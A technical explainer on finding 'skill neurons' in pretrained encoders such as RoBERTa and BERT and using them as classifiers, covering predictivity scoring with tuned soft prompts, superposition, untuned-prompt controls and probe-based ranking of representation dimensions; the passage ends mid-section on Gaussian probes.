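# Finding skill neurons in pretrained encoders and using them as classifiers

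## Skills, neurons and ways to read an answer from an encoder

A pretrained encoder is a neural network that takes in a whole text at once and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for every token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining needs no task labels. It hides some of the words in ordinary text and adjusts the network's weights until the network predicts them well. The best-known encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, date from 2018 and 2019 and are small by present standards, with about 110 million weights in their base versions. Engineers adapt a pretrained encoder to a task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. In this literature, a skill is the ability to tell apart the labels of one task, such as positive from negative, entailment from contradiction, or noun from verb.

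Some of that ability shows up in single units. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) examined RoBERTa-base on SST-2, a standard collection of labelled sentences from film reviews, and found a unit whose activation tended to be much higher on positive sentences than on negative ones. They named such units skill neurons. Radford and colleagues had reported sentiment units in an older kind of network five years earlier.

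A unit like that, or a handful of them together, could serve as a classifier. This raises the questions of how to rank tens of thousands of candidate units by how useful they are for a task, how few of the top-ranked ones are enough, and how the resulting classifier compares with the model's own word-predicting output layer and with an output layer trained for the task.

### Inside an encoder layer

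BERT and RoBERTa are stacks of identical layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design, called the Transformer, for translation. The base versions of BERT and RoBERTa have 12 layers, and between layers each token's vector has 768 coordinates. In each layer, self-attention first mixes information between positions by giving each token a weighted average computed from the vectors of all tokens in the text, to its left and to its right. A feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately, with the same weights at every position. The network adds each part's output to its input (a residual connection) and normalizes the sum.

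In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the feed-forward block is

FFN(x) = f(xKᵀ + b₁)V + b₂

Here x is the 768-coordinate vector of one token, K and V are weight matrices with 3,072 rows of 768 numbers each, b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets, and f is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The original Transformer used ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero; BERT uses a smoother relative called GELU. The activations sit in the middle of the formula, after f and before V:

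a = f(xKᵀ + b₁)

The list a has 3,072 entries, one for each feed-forward neuron in the layer. Row i of K holds the input weights of neuron i and row i of V holds its output weights, so the block comes apart into a sum over neurons:

aᵢ = f(x·Kᵢ + b₁ᵢ)

FFN(x) = a₁V₁ + a₂V₂ + … + a₃₀₇₂V₃₀₇₂ + b₂

A neuron thus measures how far x points along one direction, then adds another fixed direction to the token's vector in proportion to the result. The feed-forward block holds about two-thirds of a layer's weights, with 2 × 768 × 3,072, or 4.7 million, compared with roughly 2.4 million in self-attention.

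A neuron has one activation for every token, so a sentence of 20 tokens yields 20 values. Classifying a whole sentence with a neuron therefore requires choosing one position or taking an average or maximum over positions, and the choice matters a good deal.

### Two things called neurons

The RoBERTa base model has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 feed-forward neurons, based on the hyperparameters listed in *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019). *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a recent survey of methods for describing model components, also uses "neuron" in this sense.

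Many papers use "neuron" to mean something else. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) use it for one coordinate of the vector that a layer outputs for a token, which is better called a representation dimension. They count the embedding layer (the vectors that enter layer 1) along with the 12 layers of BERT-base, which gives 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons. Percentages are not comparable between the two definitions, because the top 1 percent is about 100 units under this definition and about 370 under the other.

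Unlike a representation dimension, a feed-forward neuron has its own weights. Wang and colleagues chose neurons for this reason, because they wanted to know how skills are spread over the model's parameters. A representation dimension's value accumulates through the residual connections, as each block adds to the same coordinate. Coordinate 300 after layer 6 is largely coordinate 300 after layer 5 with an update and a rescaling, so the 9,984 dimensions are far from independent of one another.

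There is also less reason to expect a single representation dimension to mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that multiplying the vectors between layers by an invertible matrix, and the weights that follow by its inverse, changes what every coordinate holds but not what the model computes, so nothing singles out the original coordinates. Feed-forward neurons are different because f acts on each of them separately, and mixing them before f would change the result. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and reserve the word neuron for units that have one. In BERT the argument is only approximate for representation dimensions, since layer normalization rescales each coordinate by its own learned factor. A privileged basis also makes features more likely to line up with single units but does not guarantee that they will.

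### One sentence, four readouts

The correct label for the sentence "A warm, funny film from start to finish" is positive. We can get that label from an encoder in four ways, which differ in what has to be trained and in how they use labelled examples.

The language-model head is the output layer left over from pretraining. At a hidden position it turns the final vector into a probability for every word in the vocabulary, about 30,000 entries in BERT and 50,000 in RoBERTa. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, turned this into a classifier with two ingredients: a pattern that rewrites the input as a text with one gap, and a verbalizer that assigns a word to each label. For the film sentence, the pattern might append "It was ___." and the label words might be "great" and "terrible". The probability of a label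 is then the probability of its word, divided by the total for all label words, as in the formula from *Few-Shot Text Generation with Pattern-Exploiting Training* (2020):

p(y | x) = p(v(y) | P(x)) / Σ p(v(y′) | P(x))

P(x) is the rewritten input, v(y) the word for label y, and the sum runs over all labels y′. If the head gives "great" a probability of 0.06 and "terrible" 0.02, to take invented numbers, the sentence comes out as positive with probability 0.75. The other 92 percent of the probability, spread over words such as "good" or "long", plays no part. With a hand-written pattern this readout requires no training and no task labels, only a person's choice of wording. (Schick and Schütze went on to fine-tune the model on labelled examples in this format.)

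Prompt tuning replaces the hand-written wording with trained numbers. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) puts a block of trainable vectors, called the soft prompt, in front of the embedded text. These vectors have the same format as word embeddings but need not match any word. For each labelled example, training computes the probability of the correct label word, passes the error back through the network and updates only the soft prompt, not the model's weights. Wang and colleagues gave RoBERTa-base 127 such vectors, or 97,536 trainable numbers. For SST-2, they trained these vectors on about 54,000 labelled sentences, with "Negative" and "Positive" as the label words.

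A soft prompt also makes neurons easier to study because its positions are the same for every input, so an experimenter can compare one neuron's activation on one prompt token across thousands of sentences of different lengths. The prompt comes before the text, but attention in an encoder runs in both directions, so information about the sentence reaches the prompt positions from the first layer on. (In a left-to-right model such as GPT, a prompt at the start would receive no information from the words after it.) Because the model's weights stay frozen, the neurons' input and output weights are those that pretraining produced.

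Prompt tuning does better on larger models than on small encoders, though. Lester and colleagues tested it on the SuperGLUE collection of language tasks with T5, a family of models that write out their answers. It matched full training only in models with billions of weights, and at smaller sizes the result depended heavily on how the prompt was initialized. RoBERTa-base is about a hundred times smaller than the largest T5. The comparison is slightly unfair to RoBERTa-base, because some mid-sized T5 models scored zero on many tasks by never producing a valid label, which cannot happen with a readout that only compares two label words. Still, a prompt-tuned small encoder may well be a weaker baseline than the same encoder after full training.

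A classification head is a new output layer for the task. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) places a special marker at the start of every text and feeds the head the final 768-coordinate vector at that position, called C. The head is a matrix W with one row per label, and softmax(CWᵀ) gives the label probabilities. Two labels require 1,536 new weights. Ordinary fine-tuning uses labelled sentences to adjust these weights together with all 110 million in the encoder, so it changes the pretrained network itself. Devlin and colleagues warn that without fine-tuning, C is not a meaningful representation of the sentence, because pretraining used it only to predict whether two passages followed each other. A head trained on C in a frozen BERT is therefore a much weaker baseline than a fine-tuned one.

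A probe leaves the encoder frozen and trains a separate classifier on its activations. For the film sentence, the probe could be a logistic regression on all 768 coordinates at some position and layer, fitted to the same labelled sentences as the classification head. Durrani and colleagues trained linear probes on all 9,984 dimensions of BERT to predict word-level labels such as part of speech. Frozen activations can hold nearly all the information a task needs. Devlin and colleagues tested a classifier on top of four frozen layers of BERT-base on named-entity recognition (marking the names of people, places and organizations). It came within 0.3 F1 points of fine-tuning the whole network, 96.1 against 96.4 on development data. However, that classifier was a sizeable two-layer recurrent network, which may account for some of the performance.

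High probe accuracy shows that the label can be recovered from the activations, so the information is encoded there. It does not show that the model uses the information, which would mean that altering it changes the output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey that grades claims about what a network represents, places a successful probe near the bottom of its scale and reserves the top for claims that rest on an intervention and a measured change in behaviour.

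A neuron readout makes its prediction from the activations of only a few selected neurons or dimensions. The simplest version uses one neuron and one threshold, and classifies the film sentence as positive if the activation is above the threshold. With more units, the readout is a small probe, a logistic regression on ten or a hundred activations. Very little is fitted at this last step, but labels are needed earlier to select the units and to find out whether a high activation goes with positive or with negative. When the activations come from a soft prompt, as in the work of Wang and colleagues, they also depend on earlier training on the full labelled set. A single-neuron classifier of that kind therefore relies on 97,536 trained numbers in addition to its threshold.

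### Why one unit need not match one feature

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes a neuron readout harder to justify. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

Elhage and colleagues model a hidden vector h as a sum of feature directions w₁, w₂ and so on, each multiplied by the current strength f₁, f₂ and so on of its feature. To read off feature 1, project h onto w₁. If the directions have length one, the result is

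w₁·h = f₁ + f₂(w₁·w₂) + f₃(w₁·w₃) + …

All the terms after f₁ are interference. They vanish if the directions are perpendicular, but a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions. It has room for exponentially many almost perpendicular ones, which interfere with each other slightly. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each was inactive 90 percent of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a fully active feature adds about 0.31 to its neighbour's reading. Storing the extra features is worthwhile despite this interference because rare features are seldom active together and a nonlinear function such as ReLU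 can filter out small amounts of interference.

These were small networks on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that little is clear about real ones. Indirect evidence from a language model points the same way. Feldhus and Kopf recount an attempt to describe every neuron of GPT-2 XL in words and then predict each neuron's activations from its description. Only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8, where the maximum is 1, though the low scores may be partly due to the weakness of the model making the predictions.

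Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, as Shi and colleagues point out. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, sentiment s and formality t, which are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. If the first neuron's activation is s − t and the second's is s + t, both neurons respond to both features. The best threshold on either neuron alone gets sentiment right 75 percent of the time, while the sum of the two neurons is 2s and gets it right every time. There is no superposition here, because the layer has as many dimensions as features, but the features are rotated relative to the neurons. So when the best single neuron is much less accurate than a probe on the full vector, either superposition or a rotation could be the reason.

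## Scoring single feed-forward neurons with tuned prompts

To use a single neuron as a classifier, we have to choose where to read its activation, where to put the threshold, and which label each side of the threshold stands for. Wang and colleagues used one procedure to make these choices for all 36,864 feed-forward neurons of RoBERTa-base. It sets the threshold at each neuron's average activation and assigns the labels in whichever way gives higher accuracy. That accuracy is the neuron's score, called predictivity.

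### From a tuned prompt to a ranking

The procedure begins with prompt tuning. Each input consists of the hidden word, the 127 soft-prompt vectors and the text, in that order. Wang and colleagues started from random vectors, trained on eight examples at a time and checked accuracy on a separate development set every 2,000 steps, stopping after six checks without improvement. For SST-2, the development set was 13,470 sentences drawn at random from the 67,349 in the original training set.

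From this point on, nothing in the network or the prompt changes. Each labelled sentence passes through the network, and each neuron produces one activation at each of the 127 prompt tokens. Let a(N, pᵢ, x) be the activation of neuron N at prompt token pᵢ when the input is x. The neuron's baseline at that token is its average over the training set:

ā(N, pᵢ) = (1 / |D_train|) Σ a(N, pᵢ, x)

Each neuron has a separate baseline at every prompt token, so each prompt requires 12 × 127 × 3,072, or about 4.7 million, averages. Computing them requires no labels.

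The baseline then serves as the threshold. If the activation on an input is above the baseline, we count the neuron as predicting label 1 (positive, say), and otherwise label 0. Its accuracy is the share of correct predictions on the development set:

Acc(N, pᵢ) = (1 / |D_dev|) Σ 1[ 1[a(N, pᵢ, x) > ā(N, pᵢ)] = y ]

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not, and the sum runs over all pairs of an input x and its label y. An accuracy far below one half is as useful as one far above it, because we can reverse the prediction. The predictivity at a token is therefore

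Pred(N, pᵢ) = max(Acc(N, pᵢ), 1 − Acc(N, pᵢ))

Each neuron now has 127 scores, and only the highest counts. Since a neuron might do well with one prompt by luck, Wang and colleagues trained five prompts, P₁ to P₅, from different random starts and with the training data in different orders. They averaged the five best-token scores:

Pred(N) = (1/5) Σₖ max Pred(N, p), with the maximum over all tokens p in Pₖ

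The skill neurons are those with the highest Pred(N), but no fixed score separates them from the rest. The published code, *Skill Neuron*, stores lists of top neurons for a series of cut-offs up to 19 percent.

Suppose the development set has five positive and five negative sentences. At prompt token 12, a neuron is above its baseline on one of the positive sentences and four of the negative ones. It classifies that positive sentence and the remaining negative one correctly, so Acc = 2/10 = 0.2. Its predictivity at this token is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, because it detects negative sentences fairly well. If 0.8 is the highest of its 127 scores with the first prompt, and its best scores with the other four prompts are 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, then its overall predictivity is 3.9/5 = 0.78.

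The five scores may come from different tokens and even from opposite directions. Each prompt starts from fresh random vectors, so tokens at the same position in different prompts do not correspond, and averaging token by token across prompts would make little sense. A high predictivity therefore means that the neuron separates the labels at some token in most of the prompts, though it may respond differently each time.

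### What the score can miss or inflate

At any one token, the labels determine only the direction of the prediction, while an ordinary one-neuron classifier would also fit the threshold to them. Predictivity can therefore understate what a neuron encodes when a few activations are extreme. Suppose five positive sentences have activations 3, 3, 3, 3 and 33, and five negative ones all have activation 1. The threshold is the average, 5, so only one positive sentence lies above it and the accuracy is 0.6, although a threshold of 2 would separate the labels perfectly.

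A neuron's score can overstate how well it distinguishes the labels when one label is more common than the other. If 60 percent of the development examples are positive, a neuron can score nearly 0.6 by staying above its average activation on almost every input, which happens when a few very low activations pull the average down.

Choosing the best of 127 tokens can also inflate a neuron's measured accuracy by chance. With 13,470 development sentences, and assuming balanced labels, an uninformative neuron's measured accuracy varies around 50 percent with a standard error of about 0.43 points. If the tokens were independent, the best of them, read in the better direction, would score about 51.2 percent. That is far below the top neuron's 91.6 percent on SST-2, which is close to the prompt-tuned model's accuracy, so the effect is negligible here. With only 100 development examples, however,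 the same selection would raise an uninformative neuron's measured accuracy to about 64 percent. Someone with little labelled data should therefore check the top neurons on examples not used in the ranking.

The main advantage of predictivity is that it takes little computation. Scoring every neuron takes one run through the 67,349 training and development sentences of SST-2 for each prompt. A more direct way to measure a neuron's importance is to disturb that neuron alone and see how much accuracy the model loses, but this would take a separate run through the development set for each neuron, or about 497 million sentences in total. Wang and colleagues ruled this out because it would take too much computation. Instead, they ranked the neurons and then disturbed only large groups of them to test whether the model depends on the top ones.

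### Tasks with three labels

One threshold can separate only two classes, so a task with three labels needs an extra step. MNLI, for example, is a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). If the first sentence is "Two children are playing football in the rain", then "Children are outdoors" is an entailment, "The children are asleep" is a contradiction and "The children are brothers" is neutral.

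Wang and colleagues split this task into two binary subtasks, entailment against contradiction, without the neutral pairs, and neutral against everything else. They ranked the neurons separately for each subtask but reused the soft prompts they had tuned on the full three-label task. According to the instructions for *Skill Neuron*, both subtask datasets are balanced. This is especially important for the neutral subtask, because neutral pairs make up only about a third of MNLI. Without balancing, always answering "not neutral" would be right about two-thirds of the time.

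The top neuron of each subtask then feeds a logistic regression. If a₁ and a₂ are their activations, the probability of label y is

P(y) = exp(u_y a₁ + v_y a₂ + c_y) / Σ exp(u_y′ a₁ + v_y′ a₂ + c_y′)

where the sum runs over the three labels y′. This classifier has nine fitted numbers, three for each label. Suppose a₁ is high for entailment and low for contradiction, while a₂ is high for neutral pairs. The regression can then answer "neutral" when a₂ is high and otherwise decide by a₁. It needs a₂ because the first subtask contains no neutral pairs, so nothing in that ranking determines where neutral pairs fall on a₁. When Wang and colleagues plotted the activations of the two top neurons against each other, the three labels formed three distinguishable clusters. For longer lists they took equal numbers from both rankings, so the top 100 neurons for MNLI are the top 50 for each subtask, without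 duplicates.

They treated Tweet, a collection of Twitter messages labeled positive, negative or neutral, in the same way. It is less clear how to split a task with many labels when none of them, like "neutral", is a natural one to set apart. DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia articles on 14 topics, is one such task. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only companies and athletes from DBpedia, and only business and sports from the four topics of AG News, a collection of news articles. Scores near 100 percent on these two datasets are less impressive than they look, because telling a company from an athlete is much easier than choosing among 14 topics.

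### Best token and both directions

After preliminary experiments, Wang and colleagues chose to score each neuron at its best token and to count both positive and negative correlations between activation and label. On SST-2, predictivities were much lower when they averaged over the prompt tokens or counted only positive correlations. They describe these lower values as underestimates, but the alternatives could not have given higher ones, because a maximum is never smaller than the average of the same numbers, and max(Acc, 1 − Acc) is never smaller than Acc. A neuron that scores 0.9 at one token and 0.55 at the other 126 averages 0.553, which makes it hard to distinguish from mediocre neurons. Testing whether the best-token ranking also selects better neurons would require comparing the neurons selected by each method on new data.

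There is nonetheless a good argument for using the best token. Training rewards only the probability of the right label word at the hidden position. It does not require all 127 prompt tokens to carry information about the label, and a few informative ones may be enough. (Anyone who reproduces the ranking should check this step in the code. The instructions for *Skill Neuron* offer the average and the minimum over prompt tokens as ways to combine the scores, and do not mention the maximum that appears in the formula.)

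The case for counting both positive and negative correlations is stronger. Wang and colleagues justify it by comparison with inhibitory neurons in the brain, but a simpler reason is that the label numbering is arbitrary. If we call negative reviews 1 and positive reviews 0, every Acc becomes 1 − Acc. A ranking based only on positive correlations would then change completely, although the task is the same. *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces thresholded accuracy with a correlation coefficient, whose sign records the direction.

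A replication shows how much this choice can matter. Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, applied the same scoring to prompts of 100 tokens, with five prompts for each dataset. On most datasets they found neurons that correlate positively with the label and others that correlate negatively. On QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, they found only negative ones. This is strange because even uninformative neurons should fall on both sides of 50 percent accuracy by chance. Taken at face value, the result means that a search for only positive correlations would have found no skill neurons for QNLI, but the same search with the two labels swapped would have found all of them.

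### Prompt tokens or input tokens

Earlier methods had no soft prompt and read activations from the text itself. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, took each unit's maximum activation over all tokens of a sentence. They also treated every unit as a classifier, but for concepts such as football, and scored it by average precision. They ranked the sentences from highest to lowest activation, calculated the share of sentences up to that point that contain the concept at each sentence containing it, and averaged these shares. A score of 1 means that every sentence with the concept ranks above every sentence without it. Average precision needs no threshold, but it rewards only high activations, so it misses units whose activation drops when the concept appears.

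The maximum suits the concepts that Suau and colleagues studied. Most were word senses, for which the positive sentences contained a certain word and the negative ones did not. A single token can be enough to distinguish such sentences, and for most of these concepts RoBERTa-large had a unit with an average precision above 0.90. The best scores varied widely when the positive and negative sentences contained the same word in different senses, so that only the context could distinguish them. Sentiment is often closer to this harder case. A unit that responds strongly to "funny" may reach the same maximum on "funny from start to finish" and on "never once funny".

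Wang and colleagues tried both the maximum and the average over input tokens on IMDB, a collection of film reviews, and found hardly any highly predictive neurons with either. They attribute the average to Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, but the attribution fits only loosely. Dai and colleagues looked for the neurons behind single facts in BERT. They read activations at one position, the gap in a sentence such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored each neuron by its effect on the probability P of the right answer:

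Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

Here w is the neuron's activation, and w̄ is its actual value on this sentence. The integral adds up the changes in P as w goes from 0 to w̄. Dai and colleagues approximated it in 20 steps.

They used raw activation only as a baseline, and it selected neurons that were less specific to each fact. Each method selected about four neurons per fact. For two facts with different relations, such as a capital city and a place of birth, the selections based on raw activation shared 1.92 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for the selections based on the integral. Ranking by raw activation evidently favours neurons that are active on almost any text. Predictivity avoids this problem because it compares each neuron with its own average, so constant high activity does not raise a neuron's score.

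IMDB is a hard test for both ways of combining input tokens. Many of the reviews are long, so an average dilutes the few telling words, while a maximum keeps one token and discards the rest. A prompt token can collect information from the whole review through attention. But the prompt tokens had also been tuned on 20,000 labelled reviews, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of their advantage comes from position and how much from training. Wang and colleagues leave the question of why prompt tuning helps to future work.

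### Whether the prompt has to be tuned

The neurons' weights come from pretraining alone, but the soft prompt's 97,536 numbers are trained on the task labels, so a predictive neuron's accuracy might come from the prompt. Zhong, Friedman and Chen raised the same concern about tests of factual knowledge in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021). They found that prompts other researchers had optimized to retrieve facts from language models also exploited regularities in the data used to optimize the prompts. A high score with such a prompt can therefore exaggerate how much the model learned in pretraining.

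Wang and colleagues addressed the concern by testing two kinds of untuned prompt, random vectors and human-written text. They also replaced RoBERTa with a randomly initialized model and gave it random prompts. The table shows the resulting accuracies in percent, alongside those from tuned prompts. Guessing would give 33.3 percent on Tweet and MNLI and 50 percent on the other tasks.

| Task | Random model, random prompt | RoBERTa, random prompt | RoBERTa, hand-written prompt | RoBERTa, tuned prompt |
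|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 52.8 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 91.6 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 58.0 | 76.7 | 75.1 | 92.0 |
| Tweet (sentiment) | 48.3 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 56.0 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 32.2 | 39.8 | 40.5 | 74.7 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 54.3 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| AG News (two topics) | 62.7 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 98.9 |
| DBpedia (two topics) | 60.9 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

On SST-2, the best neuron in RoBERTa reaches 78.1 percent accuracy with a random prompt, and the best neuron in a random model reaches 52.8 percent. Sentiment labels were used only to select a neuron, a token and a direction, not to train the network or the prompt, and this selection is equally possible in both models. The 25-point difference must therefore come from pretraining, which is good evidence that RoBERTa has neurons that separate positive from negative sentences before any tuning.

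The evidence is much weaker for some of the other tasks. When the prompt is random, nearly all of the tuned neuron's lead over guessing remains on the two topic tasks, roughly two-thirds on SST-2 and IMDB, a little over half on QNLI and only about a sixth on MNLI.

On Tweet, the untuned prompts seem to reveal no skill. All three untuned accuracies are close to 48 percent, above the 33.3 percent expected from guessing, but the random model does as well as RoBERTa. The random model's accuracy also had a standard deviation of 0.0 over five trials, probably because the logistic regression gave every message the most common label. If so, the real floor for Tweet is about 48 percent.

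These differences roughly follow how much single words reveal about the label. A few words are usually enough to tell a company from an athlete, and many reviews contain openly positive or negative words, but entailment depends on how two sentences relate. The low MNLI scores with untuned prompts have two possible explanations. Pretraining may have produced entailment neurons that respond properly only when the prompt is right, or the tuned prompt may combine more basic abilities of the network into a signal that happens to show up in certain neurons. Wang and colleagues prefer the first explanation and regard prompt tuning as a tool for observing neurons that already have the skill.

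Testing a tuned prompt on a random model would help to show whether the neurons' accuracy comes from pretraining or from prompt tuning, but Wang and colleagues report random models only with random prompts. If tuning could make neurons in an untrained network predict entailment with close to 74.7 percent accuracy, that figure would be no evidence of a skill from pretraining. They separately argue that the neurons they found with prompts also matter to models they adapted to the task by other methods. Like prompt tuning, those methods leave the neurons' weights frozen but train on task labels.

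The choice of label words has little effect on how the neurons rank. Wang and colleagues used "Negative" and "Positive" for every binary task, even for distinguishing business from sports. When they replaced these with random words from RoBERTa's vocabulary, the rankings stayed similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). So the top neurons do more than prepare the model to output a particular word.

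Wang and colleagues also looked for words whose embeddings point in a similar or opposite direction to the weights of the top SST-2 neuron. They concluded that these words are unrelated to sentiment, and took this as a sign that the neuron is not a simple keyword detector. Most of the words in the similar direction are meaningless fragments such as "GES" and "UNCH". But the ten words in the opposite direction include "sham", "bogus", "uneven" and "unnatural", which could all appear in a negative film review. Ten words for one neuron are weak evidence, but they count somewhat against the conclusion that the neuron is unrelated to sentiment words. They also support the claim about pretraining, because the comparison uses only the pretrained weights, with no prompt.

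Unlike these experiments, *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) studies neurons during pretraining. It reports that neurons specialize in particular functions and that neurons with the same function cluster in groups. The grouping stabilizes early in pretraining, before the functions of individual neurons do. If the same is true of skill neurons, two checkpoints from one training run could have similar groups of neurons for a task but differ in which neuron ranks first.

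## Ranking representation dimensions by weights, class means and likelihood

The predictivity metric scores each feed-forward neuron separately, using its activations on a tuned prompt. Researchers who rank representation dimensions usually use no prompt. They take the encoder's output vector for an ordinary word, such as "walked", and look for the dimensions that predict a grammatical label, such as past tense. They also tend to look for sets of dimensions, because several together may predict a label that none of them predicts alone.

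The 768 dimensions of a single BERT layer form 294,528 pairs and 2⁷⁶⁸ sets in all, which is too many to test them all. Four methods avoid this search. Linguistic correlation analysis trains a linear probe and ranks the dimensions by its weights. The Gaussian method and the latent-variable probe each train one model that can score any set of dimensions. Probeless compares average activations without training anything.

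### The weights of a linear probe

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, introduced linguistic correlation analysis for recurrent networks, which were then the usual design for translation. Durrani and colleagues later applied it to BERT. The probe is a logistic regression with one weight for every combination of dimension and label. If h is a word's vector and θ_y the list of weights for label y, then

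P(y | h) = exp(θ_y·h) / Σ exp(θ_y′·h)

where the sum runs over all labels y′. Training minimizes

L(θ) = −Σ log P(yᵢ | hᵢ) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

The first sum is the usual prediction error over the labelled words. The other two terms penalize large weights and are together called the elastic net. The λ₁ penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. When two dimensions carry nearly the same information, it tends to keep one and drop the other. The λ₂ penalty gives such dimensions similar weights instead. Dalvi and colleagues wanted both effects because they expected some labels to depend on a single dimension and others on a group.

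For one label, the ranking sorts the dimensions by the absolute value of their weights, so the direction does not matter, as with predictivity. In one of the translation networks, a single dimension was strongly positive on the present-tense verb "supports" and strongly negative on "misappropriated".

Dalvi and colleagues rank the dimensions for all labels together. For each label, they select the dimensions with the largest absolute weights until these make up a small share of the label's total absolute weight, say 1 percent, and put them at the top of the list. They then raise the share step by step to 100 percent, appending any new dimensions at each step.

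Antverg and Belinkov (2021) object in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that this ranking takes the same number of dimensions from every label, no matter how many are important for it. If ten dimensions matter for nouns and only two for interjections, the top ten would contain five for each label, and three of those for interjections would be useless. The objection may not fit the algorithm as published. If the important weights in this example are all equal and the others are zero, the published steps put eight noun dimensions and both interjection dimensions in the top ten. The equal split may come from the code that Antverg and Belinkov ran.

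Their replacement is simpler in any case. It averages each dimension's absolute weights over the L labels:

score(d) = (1/L) Σ |θ_y,d|

Averaging the weights across labels worked better in their early experiments. With many labels, however, the average can be low for a dimension that matters a lot for only one of them. Among 44 part-of-speech tags, a dimension with a weight of 2 for one tag and zero for the rest scores 0.045, less than a dimension with a weight of 0.05 for every tag.

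The ranking also depends on the two penalties. Dalvi and colleagues tried nine values for each on English part-of-speech tagging and picked 0.00001 for both by hand. Accuracy was 93.4 percent at that setting, compared with 94.0 percent without penalties, and fell to about 83 percent when they raised λ₁ to 0.001. Durrani and colleagues found choosing by hand cumbersome and error-prone, so they automated it with a score:

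S(λ₁, λ₂) = α(A_t − A_b) − β(A_z − A_l)

A_t is the accuracy of the trained probe when the activations of all but the top 20 percent of dimensions are set to zero. A_b is the same for the bottom 20 percent. A_z is the accuracy of a probe trained without penalties, and A_l is the accuracy with the penalties under test. Both α and β are 0.5. A high score means that the top dimensions give much higher accuracy than the bottom ones and that the penalties reduce accuracy only slightly.

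Suppose a probe without penalties reaches 96 percent accuracy. With mild penalties, accuracy is 95.5 percent with all dimensions, 90 percent with the top fifth and 20 percent with the bottom fifth, so S = 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 34.75. With stronger penalties, the three figures are 90, 92 and 14 percent, so S = 0.5 × 78 − 0.5 × 6 = 36. The search would choose the stronger penalties even though they make the probe 5.5 points less accurate, because α equals β and each extra point of separation therefore offsets one point of lost accuracy.

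For BERT, the penalties selected by the search differed widely between tasks. They were λ₁ = 0.001 and λ₂ = 0.01 for part-of-speech tagging, but λ₁ = 0.00001 and λ₂ = 0.000001 for CCG supertagging, which labels each word with its syntactic role and has 1,272 possible labels. So if one task's weights are spread over more dimensions than another's, some of the difference may come from the penalties rather than from BERT.

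This search takes most of the computing time, since every pair of penalties needs its own probe. Trying nine values for each penalty requires 81 probes. A probe on all 9,984 dimensions of BERT has about 439,000 weights for part-of-speech tagging and 12.7 million for CCG supertagging. Durrani and colleagues needed 3 to 18 hours on a single graphics card, depending on the task and model, with an average of 12 hours. These times include running the encoder and finding the smallest sufficient set of dimensions.

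### One Gaussian for each label

A large weight is only indirect evidence that a dimension is informative. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, suspected that weights depend too much on the penalties, on the variance of each dimension and on correlations between dimensions. They proposed to judge a set of dimensions directly by how well a probe predicts the label from it. The best set C of a given size is the one that maximizes

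Σ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ,C)

where hᵢ,C contains only those coordinates of word i that belong to C, and the sum runs over words that the probe did not see in training.

No efficient method is known for finding the best set of dimensions in general. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) includes a special case, a linear classifier with a fixed number of inputs, which an optimizer can train to a provably optimal solution. The usual shortcut is greedy selection, which picks the best single dimension, then the dimension that helps most when added to it, and so on, ranking dimensions in the order they are picked.

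With an ordinary probe, even greedy selection takes too long. The best weight for one dimension depends on which other dimensions are in the set, so every candidate set requires a newly trained probe. Choosing the first dimension takes 768 probes, choosing the second takes 767, and choosing 50 takes 37,175 in total. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues estimate the total as 768 × 50 = 38,400.

Their solution is a probe that needs training only once. For each label y, it describes the vectors of all words with that label by a multivariate Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. The distribution has a mean vector μ_y and a covariance matrix Σ_y, which records how much each dimension varies and how each pair of dimensions varies together. Bayes' rule turns these descriptions into a prediction:

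p(y | h) = p(y) N(h; μ_y, Σ_y) / Σ p(y′) N(h; μ_y′, Σ_y′)

Here N is the Gaussian density, p(y) is the share of words with label y, and the sum runs over all labels.

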